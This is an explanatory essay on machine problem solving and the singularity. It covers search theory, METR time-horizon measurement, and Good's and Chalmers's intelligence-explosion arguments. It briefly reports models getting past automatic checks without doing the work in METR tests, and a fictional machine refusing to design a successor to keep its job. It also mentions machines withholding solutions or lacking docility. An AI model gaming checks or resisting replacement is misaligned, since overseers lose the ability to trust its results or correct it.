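# Machine Problem Solving and the Singularity: What Superhuman Problem-Solving Would Bring, and How Far It Generalises

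## What machine problem solving is, and what is meant by a singularity

Machine problem solving is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) that deals with programs that work out how to reach a goal. In a chess program, for example, the programmer supplies the rules and the aim and the program finds the moves, whereas a payroll program follows steps that its programmer worked out beforehand. This research dates back to the Logic Theorist, a 1955 program that searched for proofs in symbolic logic, and now includes systems that write software and design proteins.

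Some people hold that a machine far better than humans at solving problems would matter more than any other invention, because its owners could use it to work on every other advance, including better machines. On this view, its arrival would bring on a singularity, a period of technical change too fast or too deep for people to foresee. Much of this claim depends on what counts as a problem, and writers have used "singularity" for several things that need not happen together.

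### Problems and search

The usual definition of a problem comes from *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture. To state a problem is to specify a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates for the test. To solve it is to generate a candidate that passes. A person can therefore have a test for a solution before finding one. Newell and Simon offer this as an answer to Meno's question in Plato's *Meno* of how anyone can look for something he does not know, or recognise it if he finds it.

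The generator also needs what Newell and Simon call a problem space, which consists of all the situations that can arise and the moves that turn one into another. A problem therefore has a starting situation, a set of permitted moves, a goal, and a test of success. A problem solver is a system that searches for moves that lead from a given starting situation to a given goal.

In Newell and Simon's example from school algebra, the starting situation is the equation 7X + 3 = 4X + 15. The permitted steps are to add or subtract the same amount on both sides, or to multiply or divide both sides by the same nonzero number. The goal is a line of the form "X = some number", and the test is to put that number back into the original equation and check whether the two sides are equal.

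A crude solver can ignore the permitted steps and try whole numbers, counting up from 0. The first guess, X = 0, gives 3 on the left and 15 on the right, 1 gives 10 and 19, and the fifth guess, X = 4, gives 31 on both sides. This works because the answer is a small whole number. If the 15 were 13, the answer would be 10/3, which this solver would never reach.

A better solver compares the line it has with the line it wants. The right side has an unwanted 4X, so the solver subtracts 4X from both sides and gets 3X + 3 = 15. The left side has an unwanted 3, so it subtracts 3 from both sides and gets 3X = 12. It then divides both sides by 3 and gets X = 4. The same three steps solve the altered equation just as easily, giving X = 10/3. Newell and Simon call this method means-ends analysis. It works because the solver has two pieces of information. It knows that no permitted step changes the solution,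 and it can work out the next step from the remaining difference between the two lines.

Few problems are this easy. In most of them, each situation offers several moves, each of those leads to several more, and the possibilities form a branching tree. With $B$ moves available at every turn, looking $D$ turns ahead means considering $B^D$ lines of play; for 30 moves and six turns that is 729 million. Chess has a perfect test, since anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves. Newell and Simon reported that the chess programs of their day sometimes examined a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred, because they considered only the moves worth considering. They concluded that the amount of search is no measure of intelligence. They also thought brute force was an unpromising way to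 play good chess, which proved too pessimistic. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with the help of a search that covered some 200 million positions a second.

A solver can do better than blind trial only if the problem space has a pattern that the solver can detect and act on. As Newell and Simon point out, if the solutions are scattered at random among the candidates, so that one candidate gives no hint about the next, no solver can show more intelligence than any other, though one may be luckier. A faster machine would only get through the candidates sooner.

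### Language models, reasoning models and agents

Most of the systems in the present debate search in words and code. A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to carry out language tasks, such as translating or summarising. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, its "chain of thought", before it answers. An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer, so it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

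These definitions follow Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows the difference that reasoning makes with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model proposed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checked each against the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. This is generating and testing in prose, and the test is the weak point because the model relied on its own judgement of what fits. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can replace that judgement, and developers also use such checks in training, rewarding the attempts that pass.

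### Two questions to ask of a problem

The riddle and the equation differ in how certain anyone can be that an answer is right. A problem is checkable if people or machines can easily and reliably check a proposed answer, and open-ended otherwise. Problems also differ in whether the solver already has the information it needs or somebody must first gather it.

| | Information already in hand | Information still missing |
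|---|---|---|
| **Cheap, reliable check** | A theorem; a program with a full specification and tests | The code of a combination lock |
| **No cheap, reliable check** | A good move in the middle of a chess game | A drug; a peace treaty |

A theorem belongs in the top-left box. The axioms and definitions contain everything a proof needs, and if the author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can verify it line by line (a machine-checked proof). Theorems can still be hard to prove, but the whole difficulty lies in searching for the proof. A program can belong in the same box, but it fits less well because its tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and the people who ordered it may not know what they want until they have used it.

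Whether a drug helps patients depends on facts about the body that nobody may yet have recorded, and the decisive test is a clinical trial, which can be reliable but takes years and a great deal of money. A peace treaty has no such test, because the peace holds or breaks down only once, over decades, and historians can go on disagreeing about whether the treaty had much to do with it. The missing information is also hard to get, because it is largely what each side would really accept, and both sides have reasons to hide that.

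The other two boxes show that the questions are separate. Anyone can test a code on a combination lock in a second, but five hundred failures give no hint of which of the remaining codes is right. This is a physical example of Newell and Simon's random case. In chess, the position and the rules are in plain view, but programs can only estimate the value of a quiet move in mid-game, using measures that Newell and Simon called "approximate, and often erroneous".

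Problems can also change boxes. A mathematician who restates a vague conjecture precisely in Lean turns an open-ended problem into a checkable one, though choosing which conjecture deserves the effort remains open-ended. A laboratory that publishes its measurements moves problems from the right-hand column to the left. Still, the grid shows that the claim about a superhuman problem solver is most open to doubt in the bottom right-hand box, which "every other advance" includes, because success with theorems and programs is evidence from the top left.

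### Three senses of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by going to infinity. People were applying the word to technology by 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The word has since gained many meanings. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine, three of which matter here, and complains that writers shift between them.

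The best-known meaning of "singularity" is a point beyond which we cannot predict what will happen. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create intelligence greater than human, after which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This intelligence might come from computers, from large networks and their users, from close links between people and machines, or from biology. Vinge said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

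Vinge's reasons were mostly analogies, as he admitted. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows. Humans can run through "what if" cases in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could do this much faster still would leave humans behind in a similar way, and humans could foresee the results no better than animals can foresee the results of human thought. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had been the first to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because when they tried to extrapolate carefully, they ran into things they could not imagine.

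Vinge does make a fair number of forecasts about what lies behind the wall, including that human extinction is possible and that machines of roughly human ability would still have work to do. He also describes what would happen if he were wrong. Computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further progress. The world would get some very powerful machines and a golden age, and then progress would end. On this reading, the limit on prediction is a matter of degree. It concerns what forecasters can know and leaves open how fast anything changes.

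An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. The statistician I. J. Good made the idea famous in 1965. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats it as the core sense of "singularity", with unpredictable change as a looser sense and growth to infinity as a very strict one. Chalmers also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines design faster computers, run on them, and so design the next ones sooner. Either could happen without the other; for example, a machine may become faster without becoming more intelligent.

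In the strict sense, a singularity is a point in a mathematical model where a curve has a vertical asymptote, meaning that it passes every finite height before a certain date. The speed explosion is a simple example, which Chalmers takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers, and that they are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so in the model, speed doubles infinitely many times within four years. Chalmers immediately notes that this is physically impossible.

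One prediction of this kind reached its date very recently. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates and published it in *Science* under the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. On their curve, the population roughly doubled each time the years left before that date halved. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the calculation had a margin of five and a half years either way. A historian told Gibbs that the projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. On the day itself, a little over 8 billion people were alive. Cohen attributes the difference to people choosing to have fewer children, which the equation did not account for.

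Von Foerster's curve fitted two millennia of data but went wrong some three decades before its asymptote. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone modelling AI progress believes in a real infinity. He says they typically expect the model to stop matching reality before that point, though it may describe a very large rise first. Sandberg complains that some critics notice the infinity, call it unphysical and dismiss the whole subject. That is too quick, because von Foerster's curve had an asymptote without involving machines, and an intelligence explosion could level off far above human ability without reaching infinity.

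### Two routes

A superhuman problem solver might bring about the rest of a singularity in two ways. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) describes both in a short passage, six years before Good's more famous article. Once a machine is good enough, Good writes, people can have it design an even better one, and an "explosion" will "clearly occur"; people will then hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. Good puts the two ideas in one sentence, but they are easier to judge separately.

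The first route is AI improving AI. Ord's modest early examples include models that help write the code of new models, and a system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices (grids of numbers), which neural networks do constantly. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range, including cases where humans still do nearly all the work or the gains soon taper off. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* divides the route into three loops, in which AI improves its own software, the technology of the chips it runs on, or the production of those chips. The software loop has the shortest delays because it only requires training a new model, and the production loop has the longest because it requires building factories.

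The second route is to apply AI to everything else people most want solved, such as finding a drug, negotiating a treaty or making energy cheap. This route does not depend on the first, because a solver that never improved itself could still work through a long backlog of problems in chemistry or engineering. Nor does the first route guarantee the second, since companies might improve their models very quickly while new medicines waited on clinical trials. The two routes also involve different parts of the grid. A computer can check the results of much AI research, such as whether a program runs faster or a new model scores higher on a test, although deciding what to try next is open-ended. The second route includes problems in every box, and many of the things people hope for from it are at the bottom right.

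## What would make a problem solver superhuman

Both routes start from a solver that is far better than people, but a solver can be better in several ways. Pocket calculators have been superhuman at long division for half a century, yet they cannot discover a drug. A useful definition therefore needs a range of problems and a time limit. Superhuman problem-solving means solving problems, within a stated range, that the best people, alone or in teams, cannot solve in comparable time.

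A problem solver can surpass people by working faster, running more copies at once, holding more in mind, or remembering more from one day to the next. It can also make fewer mistakes, find ideas that people would miss, or do all this on more kinds of problem.

A system can be strong in one of these and very weak in another. *A Definition of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), follows a standard theory in psychology to split the mental abilities of a well-educated adult into ten, each worth a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% overall, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have replaced GPT-5, but it still makes sense to test each ability separately, because a system can pass a general test by using a strong ability to make up for a weak one. A superhuman solver might do the same,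 so it matters which abilities can make up for which others.

### Three hard cases

The best chess engines will never lose to a person, which makes them superhuman at chess but at nothing else. It is less clear why they win. A 2026 essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, grants that engines find moves no human would, but argues that they win mainly because losing a high-level game takes a clear mistake, and engines no longer make any. Two engines would draw almost every game from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers start them from lopsided ones. Reliability can replace insight wherever one mistake decides the outcome, as in chess or in checking a long proof, but it doesn't help a chemist who already makes no mistakes and has run out of ideas.

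A thousand copies of a competent graduate student, each running at fifty times human speed, would do 50,000 years of work in one year. All of that work is useful if the problem splits into independent pieces, as searching a large archive does. But if every step depends on the one before, only one copy can work at a time, and the project goes only fifty times as fast. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, makes the same distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Someone debugging a complex system, by contrast, often discovers the next problem only by fixing the last one.

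Even research that divides well suffers from duplicated effort. In a common economic model that Ord discusses, the output of $L$ researchers is proportional to $L^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is at most 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, for example, a thousand researchers achieve about 32 times as much as one. Copies of a single student might do worse, since they had the same training and would tend to try the same things first.

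A large university can already put a thousand graduate students on a problem, so the number of copies does not make this team superhuman. Its speed does, at least for long chains of dependent steps, because no human team can do fifty years of such steps in one year. But the team may lack insight. The y-axis essay considers how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915. It also suggests a rule relating speed to insight: the time a person needs grows roughly as $10^{\text{difficulty} - \text{ability}}$. If that held for every problem, working fifty times as fast would be equivalent to about 1.7 more units of ability, since $\log_{10} 50 \approx 1.7$, and each further unit of difficulty would take ten times as long. But the evidence for the rule comes from tasks that take people from under a second to some hours. An average physicist might never have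 discovered general relativity, in which case no speed-up would help.

Knowledge of the particular job can also substitute for speed. According to the same essay, METR's own engineers did tasks from METR's codebase about ten times faster than the outsiders it hired.

The last case is a solver that settles famous conjectures but cannot choose a worthwhile question. It has plenty of insight and is plainly superhuman on stated problems in mathematics. People could supply the questions, and this might work well for a while, because good mathematicians have more questions than they can answer. But more speed and more copies would only use up those questions faster, and outside mathematics, finding a good question is often the hard part.

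METR recently tested something close to this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, its November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two tasks, and METR's staff were judging work of a kind they do themselves. Still, the results bear on the obvious remedy of having a thousand copies propose questions and keeping the best, because someone has to recognise the best questions, and that is the same sort of job as scoring arguments.

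### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that problem-solving ability, which is what "better" has referred to so far, is the wrong thing to measure. As Ord describes his view, intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently, so the right measure is capability per unit of input. The inputs can include training data, knowledge the designers built in, and the computing power the system uses to learn and answer.

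Suppose two programs play chess equally well, but one needed ten million practice games to reach that level and the other needed ten thousand. On Chollet's view, the second is far more intelligent because it learned more efficiently. The first might be superhuman at chess and still have learned it much less efficiently than a child would.

Whether slow learning matters depends on the job. Someone who wants a good chess move doesn't care how many games the engine played in training. Copying also makes slow learning less of a problem, because a model that needs a thousand times as much practice as a person has to learn the skill only once, and every copy then has it. But if a new disease has only forty recorded patients, a solver that needs ten thousand examples won't have enough to learn from. A program can therefore be superhuman on every problem that resembles its training and still be worse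 than people at the next new one. The claim that a solver will take over "every other advance" is about learning as well as skill, because many of those advances will involve problems that nobody has met before.

Efficiency is also ambiguous. A model might learn a skill from fewer examples than a person needs but use far more electricity, and there is no agreed way to weigh one input against another.

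### Why "far beyond human" has no agreed scale

The y-axis essay argues that AI ability is more like skill at football than speed at sprinting. A sprinter twice as fast as Usain Bolt would run 100 metres in about five seconds, but it is much harder to say what a footballer twice as good as Zinedine Zidane would do. People can often tell which of two systems is better, but they have no unit for how much better. Someone who scores six out of ten in a mathematics test is probably a better mathematician than a friend who scores four, but it would be silly to say 50% better.

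Chess looks like an exception, because it has a scale with a precise meaning. The Elo system gives every player a rating $R$, and the gap between two ratings predicts the result:

$$\text{odds that A beats B} = 10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}$$

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. An engine that gains a steady 50 points a year therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.33 every year, or by ten every eight years. Its progress is linear in Elo but exponential in odds. Ord notes that papers have contrasted chess, where AI supposedly improves only linearly, with fields where it improves exponentially. This contrast may come entirely from the choice of scale, because an Elo rating is the logarithm of an underlying measure of strength.

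The odds that one player beats another also don't show how much better that player is, because they depend partly on the contest. Suppose Alice gets 10% more work done than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always choose Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50% will choose her not much more than half the time. Similarly, a model that beats another in 99.9% of programming contests has odds of about a thousand to one, but it isn't necessarily a thousand times better at programming.

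### How METR measures time horizons

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, which avoids arbitrary units. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a 50% time horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

The version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has an automatic check of success. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (an average that dampens very long ones). Where it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates. It then gives a model the same tasks, usually six times each, and reviewers look for runs in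 which the model got past the check without doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, $\alpha$ reflects the model's ability, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes. With made-up values of $\alpha = 4.2$ and $\beta = 0.6$, the 50% horizon is $2^7$, or 128 minutes, and the 80% horizon is about 26 minutes.

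METR warns that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

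A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can take over two hours of an employee's work. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who don't know the codebase or what happened in last week's meeting. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), adds that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length. Month-long projects are also hard to measure because people usually do them together, and none of METR's tasks at the time involved working with a person. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times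 as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which starts from models' scores on a different index.

The numbers are also rough. In January, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that people had done only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR later called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed their doubling time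 by less than 10%. The check could not cover one possible bias, that METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks.

Even a reliable trend in minutes doesn't measure how fast ability is growing. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The y-axis essay has a starker example. On METR's later figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If minutes measured ability, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

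Horizons could even become infinite without anything very dramatic happening. In August 2026, Ord compared them to the mean time between failures, a measure engineers use for machines. A system that fails on average once in 100 hours completes a one-hour job about 99% of the time, and one that fails once in 1,000 hours does so about 99.9% of the time. A system that never fails has an infinite mean time between failures, but its success rate is only slightly higher, at 100%. Likewise, an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test, whatever their length. The system might still be slow to learn or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems.

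Something like this has already happened on a variant of METR's scale. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which it is more reliable than METR's human testers, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. That is the point where the model's curve crosses the human one:

$$\log_2 t = \frac{\alpha - \alpha_h}{\beta - \beta_h}$$

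The subscript $h$ marks the human values. As the two slopes, $\beta$ and $\beta_h$, approach each other, the denominator approaches zero and the horizon rises steeply. For Claude Opus 4.5 it came to 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The post's author warned against taking this figure seriously because METR's testers had no strong incentive to finish the long tasks. The horizon drops to 35.9 minutes if we assume that well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks.

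## The argument that superhuman problem-solving would bring all further advances

A model could have an infinite time horizon on METR's tasks and still not cure any disease. Anyone who expects superhuman problem-solving to bring all other advances therefore has to explain how it would do so. The best-known explanations come from Good in 1965 and from Chalmers, who reconstructed Good's reasoning step by step in 2010.

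### The last invention

In 1959, Good estimated that a machine able to design a better one would cost perhaps $100 million. He thought people would no longer need to work after the explosion that followed. The result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, so he thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving people. Good also suspected that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was near a "critical size". The world would then go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many.

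*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) turns this into an argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later writers often drop that condition. Chalmers quotes the sentence without it, as does Yudkowsky (2013) in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

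Good also answered an objection that the British scientist B. V. Bowden had made on television in 1962. Bowden saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be a waste of money, but thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no evidence for that figure. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times as much. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative, because the machine might make the human race redundant.

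Much of Good's conclusion follows from his definition. An ultraintelligent machine is better than people at every intellectual activity, so it is better at designing machines and finding drugs. It is uncertain whether anyone will build such a machine. A machine could far surpass people at proving theorems and writing programs and still not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense. The definition also compares the machine with "any man", but thousands of people work together to design computers, so a machine could outperform each engineer and still do worse than the industry that built it.

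### Five premises

The argument is easier to test with its assumptions written out separately:

1. People can build a superhuman problem solver.
2. Its ability covers most of the problems that matter.
3. Designing better problem solvers is one of those problems.
4. Unsolved problems are the main thing holding other advances back.
5. People put the solutions to use.

If all five premises are true, the solver would bring nearly all further advances, and much sooner than people would have made them. If one is false, part of this conclusion usually still holds.

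If nobody can build the solver, the argument is only hypothetical. People would continue to make advances themselves, with better and better tools.

Suppose instead that people build a solver that is superhuman only on problems whose solutions can be checked easily and reliably. It might make further human mathematicians unnecessary while new drugs and treaties kept coming at roughly the old pace, with some help from better software. The solver could try to design another solver that was good at treaties. But somebody would have to judge whether the new solver was good at them, which is hard for the same reason that judging a treaty is hard.

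A solver that cannot design better solvers could still get through much of the backlog of unsolved problems. It would bring many advances, but not those that depend on problems too hard for it.

If unsolved problems are not the main obstacle, the solver would produce designs and hypotheses faster than anyone could test them, and the world would change only as fast as experiments and construction allowed. People may also fail to use solutions they already have. Measles has had an effective vaccine since the 1960s and still kills tens of thousands of people a year, most of them children. Good's condition that the machine be docile also matters, because people cannot use solutions that a machine or its owner withholds.

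The word "most" in the second premise also leaves a gap in the argument. Suppose a typical advance depends on solving ten separate problems, and the solver has a 90% chance of solving each one. It would complete only about 35% of advances without human help, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. People would have to solve the remaining problems, and how soon the other 65% of advances arrived would depend on how fast they worked.

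### Chalmers's version

Chalmers argues for something narrower, that machines will become far more intelligent than people. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one that is as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
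3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. He qualifies each premise and the conclusion with "absent defeaters." He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

To support the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. AI+ then follows if people can easily improve on the method that produced AI. Some methods would not allow this. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses, and a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks more promising because developers can improve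 the learning algorithm or train for longer.

The step to AI++ depends on the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. It implies that if people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on.

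Because some people doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing, Chalmers also gives a version without it. He replaces intelligence with two capacities, $G$ and $H$. $G$ is self-amplifying, which means that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with still more. $H$ is a capacity that people care about. The argument then has two premises:

1. $G$ is self-amplifying, starting from people.
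2. $G$ "loosely tracks" $H$, which means that a large enough increase in $G$ will raise $H$ to any given level.

Therefore, absent defeaters, both $G$ and $H$ will rise far above human levels. To see why, write $G_0$ for the human level of $G$, and suppose people can create a system with $\delta$ times as much, where $\delta$ is more than 1. Each system can then create one with at least $\delta$ times its own $G$, so after $n$ generations

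$$G_n \ge \delta^n G_0$$

With $\delta = 1.1$, it takes 49 generations to reach a hundred times the human level. If the gain instead halved each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, $G$ would never get more than about 21% above the human level. The first premise is therefore sensitive to diminishing returns, which Chalmers regards as perhaps the most serious obstacle of its kind.

The second premise corresponds to the claim that a solver's ability covers most of the problems that matter. $G$ might be programming skill, which plausibly helps in making better programmers. $H$ might be the capacity to do science, wage war, make peace or be happy. Chalmers notes that many or most of these capacities do not amplify themselves, so they will grow explosively only if they correlate with one that does. He calls it an open question how far they correlate, and warns that abilities that go together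 in people may not do so in machines.

Loose tracking is also a very weak correlation. Suppose that $H$ is skill at making peace and equals the logarithm of $G$ to base 10. Then $G$ loosely tracks $H$, because a large enough $G$ will produce any amount of skill. But each additional unit of $H$ takes ten times as much $G$, or about 24 generations of 10% growth. Both of Chalmers's premises could therefore be true while programs improved enormously and diplomacy hardly changed. He suggests a way around this, in which $G$ needs to track only the capacity to create systems that have $H$. A brilliant programmer who cannot make peace might still write a program that can, but this helps only if the programmer can tell whether the program works.

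Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He divides defeaters into two groups:

- **Situational:** disasters, such as a nuclear war, and shortages of resources, such as energy or money.
- **Motivational:** a lack of interest in creating more intelligent systems, and active prevention, for instance by law or military force.

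The machines themselves could lack interest in designing better machines. Good mentioned a science fiction story about a machine that refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could gradually improve itself instead. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational.

A critic writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) treated this condition as an escape clause. Without a classification of the defeaters, the critic argued, Chalmers has said only that something is true unless something else prevents it. Chalmers's paper does classify them, and it doesn't count every obstacle as a defeater. If intelligence has a ceiling just above the human level, or if returns diminish quickly, the argument is wrong, and Chalmers cannot call either of these a defeater. He admits that the distinction is blurred. A shortage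 of chips, for example, might stop a machine from using its capacity to build a successor, or it might mean that the machine never had that capacity.

Even if every step of this argument works, its conclusion is only about what machines could do. Chalmers mentions a cure for all known diseases as a possible benefit, but none of his premises is about laboratories, patients or factories. To get from AI++ to the cure, he would also need to assume that unsolved problems are the main obstacle and that people use the solutions.

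### Whether general problem solving makes sense

Some critics reject the idea of a general problem solver, often citing the "no free lunch" theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. These theorems show that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) uses this result against definitions of artificial general intelligence that claim true generality.

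For example, three closed boxes each contain a red ball or a blue ball, and the aim is to find a red one by opening as few boxes as possible. The theorem gives equal weight to all eight possible arrangements. If the first box holds a blue ball, four arrangements remain, and the second and third boxes each hold a red ball in two of them. What the solver has seen doesn't help it choose the next box, so no order of opening is better on average than any other.

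The argument depends on counting all the arrangements equally, which assumes that the world has no structure. If the person who packed the boxes usually used one colour for all three, a blue ball in the first would be a good reason to give up on the other two. Newell and Simon make much the same point about solutions scattered at random. General problem solving would be impossible if nothing were evidence for anything else, but in the real world some things are evidence for others.

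François Chollet cited no free lunch in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, as proof that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded.) His main example is a coin that may be biased. An old rule due to Laplace says that after $M$ heads and $N$ tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is

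$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After a thousand heads in a row, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 99.9%. Someone who gives every sequence of heads and tails equal weight would still say 50%, because a thousand heads followed by a tail counts as much as a thousand heads followed by another head. Laplace's rule can learn any bias, and it does only slightly worse than the 50% guess if the coin is fair.

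The rule still misses many patterns. If heads and tails strictly alternate, it keeps giving heads a chance of about 50%, while a person soon spots the pattern. Yudkowsky ranks Solomonoff induction above people. It is a mathematical ideal that considers every pattern a computer program could generate and gives more weight to patterns with shorter programs. It would learn any pattern that has a short program, but nobody can carry it out. Generality therefore comes in degrees, and one predictor is more general than another if it does well in more of the situations the real world is likely to produce.

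A similar ideal exists for solving problems. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a method, now called universal search, that works on any problem with a reliable check. It runs every possible program at once and gives shorter programs more time, so that a program $\ell$ bits long gets a share of $2^{-\ell}$. It checks whatever each program produces and stops when an answer passes. If some program of $\ell$ bits would find and check an answer in $t$ steps, universal search will find one within roughly

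$$2^{\ell} \times t \text{ steps}$$

The factor $2^{\ell}$ does not depend on the size of the problem, so in theory universal search is as fast as the best possible program, up to a constant factor. That constant makes it useless in practice. For a program of 100 bits, about the length of a dozen characters of text, the factor is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Even if the program ran in a billionth of a second, universal search could take 40 trillion years, and most useful programs are far longer than 100 bits.

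Levin's method shows that a general solver for checkable problems is possible and even simple, but the method has no knowledge of the subject to guide which programs it tries first. If such knowledge cut the useful program from 100 bits to 50, because the other half was already in a library, the search would be about a million billion times faster. A practical general solver needs a great deal of this knowledge, and the knowledge has to apply to many subjects. Levin's method also needs a way to check each answer, so it can't help with problems that lack one, such as drafting a peace treaty.

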